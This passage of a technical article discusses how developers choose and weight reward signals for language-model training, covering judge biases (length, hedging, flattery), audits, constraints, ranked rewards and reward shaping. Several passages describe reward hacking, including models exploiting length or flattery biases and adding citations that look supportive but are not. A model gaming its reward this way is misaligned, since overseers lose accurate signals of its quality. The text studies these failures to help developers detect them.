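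To estimate the role of length, they used a simple model. The win rate is 50% plus a length component, L, and a component for everything else, Q. Reversing which answer is longer changes only the sign of L:

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so length accounts for 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. With only 12 lawyers, the 95% interval for that share is about 44% to 94%. Yang and colleagues don't claim that all of the length effect is bias. A longer legal answer may contain more useful analysis, and expanding a weak answer may improve it.

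With length balanced, the model predicts a win rate of 57%, not far above the rubrics' 54.2%. The figures come from different sets of answers, and the researchers didn't repeat the rubric scoring with the lengths reversed, so length may have raised the rubrics' figure too. The overall comparisons were still faster and, on the original answers, more accurate. But if a developer used them to filter aspects, they would probably readily pass a reward for thoroughness and reject one for brevity, whether or not the extra length was useful.

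Gupta and colleagues found another case in which one broad question worked better. They moved sentences into the wrong sections of clinical notes and asked judges either one general question about misplaced content or separate questions about particular pairs of sections. On average, a separate question caused fewer false alarms than the general one, but asking several made at least one false alarm more likely. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the general question gave a false alarm on 38% of clean notes. The separate questions averaged 18%, but at least one of them gave a false alarm on 47% of the notes. For a single verdict on the whole note, the general question was better with all three models they tested.

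### Length, confidence and flattery

Reward models have biases that affect which aspects agree with them. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them recent and high-performing. To test for length bias, they used a language model to expand correct answers to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to about 480. The oldest reward model favoured the longer versions. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A brevity reward could therefore pass the filter with one judge and fail with another, however useful brevity was for the task.

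Overall judgments are also likely to mishandle uncertainty. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure" before a correct answer, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included the hedge. An aspect reward for admitting uncertainty when an answer is wrong would disagree with these models on most such pairs.

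The flattery test used questions for which a reward model already ranked the correct answer highest. Fein and colleagues added a wrong answer to the user's message and checked whether the model now ranked that answer highest. It did so in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model, and in more than half for two of the five models. On these questions, an aspect reward for correcting users' mistakes would disagree with those two models more often than random scores would, so a filter that used either model as the judge would treat it as worse than noise.

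Telling the judge to avoid flattery may not be enough. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted a reward model to the preferences of Gemma, an open language model, after instructing Gemma to follow the principles that Anthropic uses for Claude. Those principles explicitly discourage flattery, but the reward model still gave it a positive weight. A second version, in which undesirable behaviours couldn't raise the score, was less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

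A judge can also give a long response a high score when it doesn't answer the question. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) describes judges that mistook background knowledge and good organisation for substance. In one case, a response of about 14,000 tokens mostly discussed a general streaming method instead of the user's central question. Such a judge would agree with a reward for rich detail and often disagree with a reward for answering the question.

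Correcting the judge before using it as a filter would help with some of these biases. Fein and colleagues removed the direction in a reward model's internal activations that corresponded to a bias. This reduced the length and uncertainty biases, and accuracy on a general benchmark stayed close to its original 70.1%. It didn't work for flattery, because the reward models also became less likely to agree with users who were right. Biases can also be linked. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment in which a language model trained to exploit either a reward model's length bias or its flattery bias came to exploit both more.

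### Following one omission through the filter

Suppose a developer is training a model to write research reports and has two candidate aspect rewards. One measures fluency. The other measures evidence, meaning the share of an answer's main claims that it backs with specifics. The two versions of the answer about the water and sanitation target might score as follows. (The scores are invented.)

| | Holistic judge | Fluency | Evidence | Total with both aspects | Total after filtering |
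|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answer | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.50 | 1.60 |
| Answer without the evidence | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 2.15 | 1.65 |

The judge gives both answers 0.80 because each is on topic, well organised and confident. The developer excludes this pair as a tie when calculating the inconsistency rates, so the evidence reward gets no credit for ranking the answers correctly.

The filter's decision therefore depends on other pairs, in which the answers also differ in wording, length and structure, and the judge chooses based on those differences. Suppose the judge prefers the better-supported answer in 52% of these pairs and the more fluent answer in 70%, with no ties on either aspect. The inconsistency rates are then 48% for evidence and 30% for fluency. With a cut-off of 40%, the developer keeps fluency and drops evidence.

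During training, the model writes both versions in response to the same question. With both aspects in the reward, the original would have scored 0.35 higher. After filtering, the version without evidence scores 0.05 higher, only because it reads a little more smoothly. In a group of two answers, the size of a GRPO update doesn't depend on the size of the gap, so the small lead in fluency pushes the model as hard as the lead in evidence would have, but in the opposite direction. Over many such updates, the model learns to replace specific evidence with smooth generalities. The judge's score stays at 0.80 throughout, so a developer who tracks only that score won't notice the loss.

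## Deciding whether to keep an aspect the judge contradicts

In the last example, the filter dropped the evidence reward because it disagreed with the judge on 48% of pairs. A reward that scored answers at random would disagree on about 50%, so a developer can't tell from this rate whether the reward is faulty or the judge overlooks evidence. To find out, the developer needs information beyond the reward's and judge's scores.

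### Auditing the disagreements

The most direct check is to draw a random sample of pairs on which the aspect and the judge disagree, and have experts or an independent check, such as a search of the cited sources, determine which response is better. If there are no ties, exactly one signal is right on each of these pairs. On all other pairs, the two signals are right or wrong together, so any difference in accuracy comes from the disagreements. If I is the inconsistency rate and q is the share of disagreements on which the aspect is right, then:

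aspect's accuracy − judge's accuracy = Iq − I(1 − q) = I(2q − 1)

Suppose I is 0.45 and the auditors side with the aspect in 130 of 200 cases. Then q is 0.65, and the aspect is 0.45 × 0.30 = 13.5 points more accurate than the judge. Dropping it would remove the better signal. The 95% interval for q runs from about 58% to 72%, so the aspect's advantage is between 7.5 and 19.5 points. With only 50 audited cases and the same q, the advantage could be anywhere from about 2 to 25 points.

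The audit also shows that the judge is wrong on at least Iq, or 29%, of all pairs. Its full error rate is probably higher, because both signals can be wrong when they agree. Estimating that rate requires also auditing some of the pairs on which they agree.

An aspect that wins fewer than half of its disagreements with the judge can still be useful. The half-noise measure of factual accuracy and the near-copy of the clarity score would each win only about 42% of their disagreements with the earlier judge that responded only to clarity. But the factual measure raised that judge's accuracy by five points, while the near-copy added nothing. A developer can tell the two apart by auditing the judge against the sum of the judge and the aspect. For the factual measure, the sum and the judge disagree on 30% of pairs and the sum is right on 59% of those, which gives the five-point gain.

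Auditors make mistakes too. Random mistakes pull q towards 50%, so if auditors are right 85% of the time, an observed q of 65% implies a true value of about 71%. Systematic mistakes that auditors share with the judge are worse, because the audit will then confirm them. Auditors should therefore have the source documents and enough time to check them, and shouldn't know which response each signal preferred.

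It also helps to ask auditors which response has more of the property and, separately, which is better overall. If the evidence reward correctly identifies the better-supported answer but the auditors prefer the other one because it answers the question, the scorer works, and the developer has to decide how much weight to give evidence.

The formula counts every error equally, so it undervalues aspects that catch rare but serious errors. A judge that cannot detect invented quotations disagrees with the earlier quotation detector on only 2% of pairs, so even a perfect detector would gain at most two points. A developer may still want to keep the detector because invented quotations are serious errors.

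The formula is simple arithmetic. The recommendation to choose rewards this way is supported only by argument, because no one seems to have published an experiment that trains models on rewards selected by such an audit.

### Planting a known error

A developer can also add an error to a good response and check which score drops, as *Time to REFLECT* did with judges. Harmless edits, such as paraphrases, are a useful control because any change can move a score. Suppose that removing evidence lowers the aspect's score in 90 of 100 responses and the judge's in 50, while a paraphrase lowers the aspect's in 10 and the judge's in 45. The aspect then detects missing evidence, but the judge barely does, because its score drops almost as often after a paraphrase.

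If the error doesn't lower the aspect's score, the aspect's scorer needs repair. If it lowers both the aspect's score and the judge's, the judge can detect the error, and it probably disagrees with the aspect on ordinary pairs because it gives other merits more weight.

A planted error tests only for a problem the developer has thought of. A scorer can catch every planted error and still raise mostly false alarms on ordinary responses, so the audit is needed too. Researchers have shown that planted errors reveal when a judge can't detect a kind of error, but using planted errors to select rewards is untested.

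### Setting a floor

When an aspect is reliable and its failures are serious, a developer can make it a constraint. Training still maximises the judge's score, but the aspect has to meet a minimum, such as "at least 95% of answers contain no invented quotations". ALaRM does the reverse, counting the aspect only when the judge's score is above a threshold.

The usual method subtracts a penalty for violations and adjusts the penalty's weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, during training:

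new weight = old weight + step size × (violation rate − limit), but never below 0

With a limit of 5% and a step size of 10, a violation rate of 8% raises the weight by 0.3 and a rate of 3% lowers it by 0.2, regardless of agreement with the judge.

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to language models. Annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each response safe or unsafe. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a "cost model" on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels, where a cost above zero meant unsafe. They then maximised the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. Human evaluators found that the model became more helpful and less harmful over three rounds of training.

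A limit on average cost allows some unsafe responses, because three safe responses with a cost of −1 each can offset one unsafe response with a cost of 3. The method also takes a lot of compute. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that it involves training three models.

Later work has tried to strengthen the guarantee. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) aims for a stated probability that the trained model meets its limit, which Safe RLHF doesn't provide. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the changing multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the expected cost is over the limit. One of its objections to multipliers is that their guarantees hold for an average over training. Developers deploy the final model, as *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe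 LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) points out. For developers who can't retrain a model, *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the model writes its answer. All these guarantees concern the measured cost, so they don't cover harms that the cost model misses.

In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to GRPO and limited the share of responses that break a rule, so that good responses can't offset bad ones. They trained a vision-language model to plan driving routes, with a target of 99% compliance with rules on avoiding collisions, driving in the correct direction and staying in the drivable area. The table shows results on real driving scenes.

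| Method | Stays on drivable area | Progress along route | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Fixed weights, tuned by hand | 76.5% | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Any violation sets the score to zero | 80.0% | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| Constraints | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 |

Drivable area compliance fell below its starting level even though the fixed weights gave it 80% of the total. Constraints raised compliance substantially, with somewhat less progress, but it did not reach the 99% floor. On harder synthetic scenes, it was only 83.0%. The floor is therefore a target for training, and a developer still has to check whether the model meets it.

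In a language-model experiment on school mathematics, Girgis and colleagues rewarded short answers and set floors on correctness and format. Their 7B model got 88.7% of problems right, compared with 76.8% for GDPO, which has no floors, but it used about twice as many tokens (257 against 127). An older constrained method based on PPO did about as well at this size, with 89.1%, but much worse at 3B.

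If GRPO normalises the sum of the reward and the penalties, changing one multiplier also changes the influence of the others. Girgis and colleagues therefore standardise each signal before summing them, as GDPO does. In the driving test, this raised drivable-area compliance from 88.7% to 92.8%.

These experiments support using constraints to protect an aspect, but none of them used an aspect that an agreement filter had rejected. A constraint also makes a faulty aspect more dangerous, because the multiplier keeps rising as long as the model's score is below the floor. And a model may meet the floor in an unhelpful way, as when Wang and colleagues' models avoided unsupported sentences partly by saying less. A floor on factuality therefore probably needs to be paired with one on coverage.

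### Ranking the signals

A developer may know which aspects matter most without being able to assign them numerical weights. HERON, introduced in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023), needs only a ranking of the aspects. It compares two responses on the most important signal and prefers the higher-scoring one if their scores differ by more than a set margin. Otherwise it moves to the next signal, and it discards the pair if no signal produces a large enough difference. The resulting preferences are used to train a reward model, or to train the language model directly through DPO.

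The default margin is one standard deviation of the signal's scores. If scores are normally distributed and unrelated, the top signal decides 48% of pairs, the second 25% and the third 13%, so lower-ranked signals still have a real effect.

A detector for a rare, serious error could come before the judge. The quotation detector would decide the 3.9% of pairs in which only one response has an invented quotation, and the judge would decide the rest. A less certain aspect could come after the judge. In the water and sanitation example, the judge gave both answers 0.80, so the evidence reward would have decided the pair. But the evidence reward would have no effect whenever the judge scored the unsupported answer clearly higher for its style.

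Bukharin and colleagues tested HERON on HelpSteer, whose responses have human scores for five qualities. They ranked correctness first, followed by helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Four automated judges preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's in 64.6% of cases on average, compared with 56.1% for an equally weighted sum and 57.1% for a sum whose weights declined down the ranking. However, the HERON model was trained with DPO and the weighted-sum models with REINFORCE, so the ranking may not account for the whole gap.

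The coding results are closer. With 50 attempts per problem, the model trained with HERON solved 10.19% of a set of programming problems, and the model trained with the best hand-designed reward solved 9.81%. With one attempt, the figures were 1.72% and 1.71%. HERON used an extra scaling step that the researchers tuned for this task. Training with HERON took 25% longer on average than training with a weighted sum, though a ranking needs less tuning.

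The margin can produce circular preferences. Suppose three responses score 0, 0.8 and 1.6 on the top signal, and the margin is 1. The top signal ranks the third response above the first because their scores differ by more than the margin. The next signal decides the other two comparisons, and it may rank the first response above the second and the second above the third. Removing the margin prevents this circle, but then even trivial differences in the top signal decide the ranking. Leng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in CONCUR, where any difference in the primary reward, however small, outranks the secondary rewards.

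HERON suits cases where the signals have a clear order of importance. Its experiments tested ranked signals in general, but using the ranking to keep an aspect that the judge fails to detect is an untested extension.

### Learning the weights from people

A developer who has many aspects and a good set of overall human ratings can fit a model that predicts the ratings from the aspect scores. The fitted model gives weight to information that the agreement rate does not capture. In the clarity example, factual accuracy gets full weight in a regression on trustworthy ratings but would get no weight in a regression on the judge's own scores.

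The ratings therefore determine whether the method helps. Sprejer and colleagues tested this by training their combination of ten judges on corrupted simulated ratings. The combination still explained over half of the variation when they added random noise to 30% of the ratings, but less than 40% when half of the ratings came from simulated raters who avoided extreme scores.

These figures measure how well exact ratings are predicted, which is a stricter test than most training requires. A rater who scores everything two points too high makes the predictions worse but still ranks the responses in the same order. A rater who never notices missing evidence would do more damage, but Sprejer and colleagues did not test that. Ratings from an audit, in which people check the sources, would be a safer basis than quick overall impressions.

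Learned weights can also be too low for a safety aspect, as may have happened with harmlessness in that experiment, so a developer should probably set a minimum weight for it instead of relying on the fit. Researchers have tested learned combinations as predictors, but Sprejer and colleagues did not train a language model on theirs.

### Lowering an aspect's weight

If the audit is inconclusive, giving the aspect a smaller weight is a reasonable compromise. The next table shows the clarity-only judge's accuracy after adding an aspect that could be the half-noise measure of factual accuracy or pure noise.

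| Weight on the aspect | If it is a half-noise measure | If it is pure noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 72% |
| 1 | 80% | 67% |

If both possibilities are equally likely, a weight of 0.5 gives the best average result. Keeping the aspect at full weight does worse on average than dropping it, because the possible loss is larger than the possible gain.

During training, GRPO's normalisation can give an aspect with even a tiny weight a full-sized effect when the main reward is tied, as with Li and colleagues' brevity reward. This helps if the judge misses something the aspect detects correctly, but it also magnifies the aspect's noise.

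Leng and colleagues provide the most direct test. They found that halving the weight of every secondary reward improved the models' mathematics far less than dropping those rewards did. On writing, full weight, half weight and no weight all scored below CONCUR, which edits the scores instead of the weights. Leng and colleagues tried only one intermediate weight and did not check whether the secondary rewards were right.

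A more elaborate alternative keeps the weights and corrects the conflict between updates. Chen and colleagues compute a separate update for each objective, then adjust the combined update to help whichever objective would benefit least. They cap each objective's share of the correction at the weight the developer gave it, so an unimportant objective can't dominate it. Their method reached better trade-offs in summarisation and safety than other methods that train directly on preferences. The developer still has to choose the weights, and a poor scorer pushes the model in the wrong direction.

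### Adding detail without changing the goal

Potential-based shaping uses a finer signal to guide learning while leaving the coarse reward in charge of the final result. The developer assigns each stage of a response a number called its potential, such as an estimate of how promising the text is so far. Each step then earns an extra reward:

extra reward = γ × (potential after the step) − (potential before the step)

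γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards. Language-model training often sets it to 1, in which case the potential must be 0 at the end of the response.

| Answer | Potential at the start, after each of two sentences and at the end | Extra rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well supported | 0.2, 0.6, 0.8, 0 | +0.4, +0.2, −0.8 | −0.2 |
| Unsupported | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | −0.1, 0, −0.1 | −0.2 |

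Each potential is added once and subtracted once, so everything cancels except the starting value. Both answers have the same prompt, so they lose the same 0.2, and the coarse reward alone determines which has the higher total. The supported answer gets its credit earlier, which can speed up learning.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999) that this kind of reward never changes which behaviour is best. They also showed that no other kind of added reward guarantees this without further knowledge of the task. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, shaping produces the same updates as giving the learner better initial estimates of each action's value.

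Ordinary bonuses have no such guarantee. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe an experiment in which a simulated cyclist was rewarded for riding towards a goal but not penalised for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. A potential-based bonus would have penalised riding away as much as it rewarded riding back. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses for each step can favour longer sequences of actions, and ALaRM's bonus for every sentence carries the same risk.

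Because of this guarantee, shaping can't correct a judge that gives supported and unsupported answers the same score. The two answers remain equally good after shaping, however accurate the evidence reward is. Shaping is better suited to a signal that is correct but gives little guidance, such as a check of the final answer after a long solution.

It also needs an algorithm that credits individual steps. Standard GRPO compares whole responses to the same prompt, so the constant −0.2 drops out and shaping has no effect. *TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, applies a potential-based signal to groups of whole attempts, so the paper describes the theorem as support for the design, not as a guarantee. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves the result for language-model agents, but its experiments set every potential to zero and so don't test it.

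The toxicity experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closer to a practical test. Sentence-level rewards worked better in that experiment than one final score. Apart from a constant, the sentence-level rewards add up to the final score.

A developer can also give up the guarantee deliberately. *Tev* (2026) rewards agents for partial progress on long tasks, so a failed attempt that made some progress scores higher than one that made none. Every successful attempt still scores higher than every failed one. Rewarding partial progress is useful when most attempts fail and the final check can't distinguish between the failures.

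### Repeating the tests during training

An aspect worth keeping at the start of training may not be worth keeping later. Suppose the evidence reward wins 130 of 200 audited disagreements at first. The model then learns to add citations that look relevant but don't support its claims, and the scorer accepts them. In a second audit, the inconsistency rate is 0.50 and the aspect wins only 90 of 200. The formula now puts the aspect 5 points below the judge, with an interval from about −12 to +2, so it is uncertain whether the aspect is really worse. But the fall in q from 65% to 45% is too large to be chance.

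The opposite can happen if the model finds a weakness in the judge. The inconsistency rate may rise in both cases, and only an audit of new responses shows which signal the model has learned to exploit. The rate can also stay the same while q changes, so a developer shouldn't wait for the rate to change before auditing again.

Some existing methods already repeat their measurements during training. Bukharin and colleagues offer an optional version of HERON that generates new responses with the latest model, compares them and updates the reward model, because responses from a poor starting model may be unrepresentative. Dai and colleagues collected new labels and retrained both of their scoring models in each round. From the second round, they also added prompts that had provoked unsafe answers. Because they made these changes together, the improvement can't be credited to the new measurements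 alone. CONCUR-A also tests agreement throughout training, but its test can't detect what the primary reward fails to measure.

The main reason to repeat audits is therefore the evidence that conflicts change during training. Recomputing the inconsistency rate takes little extra computation, because training already produces both scores. Expert time is the main expense, so a developer might audit only the checkpoints that are candidates for release and a few in between. Each audit needs newly generated responses, including those used for planted errors, because the model's writing may have changed in ways that affect the scorers.
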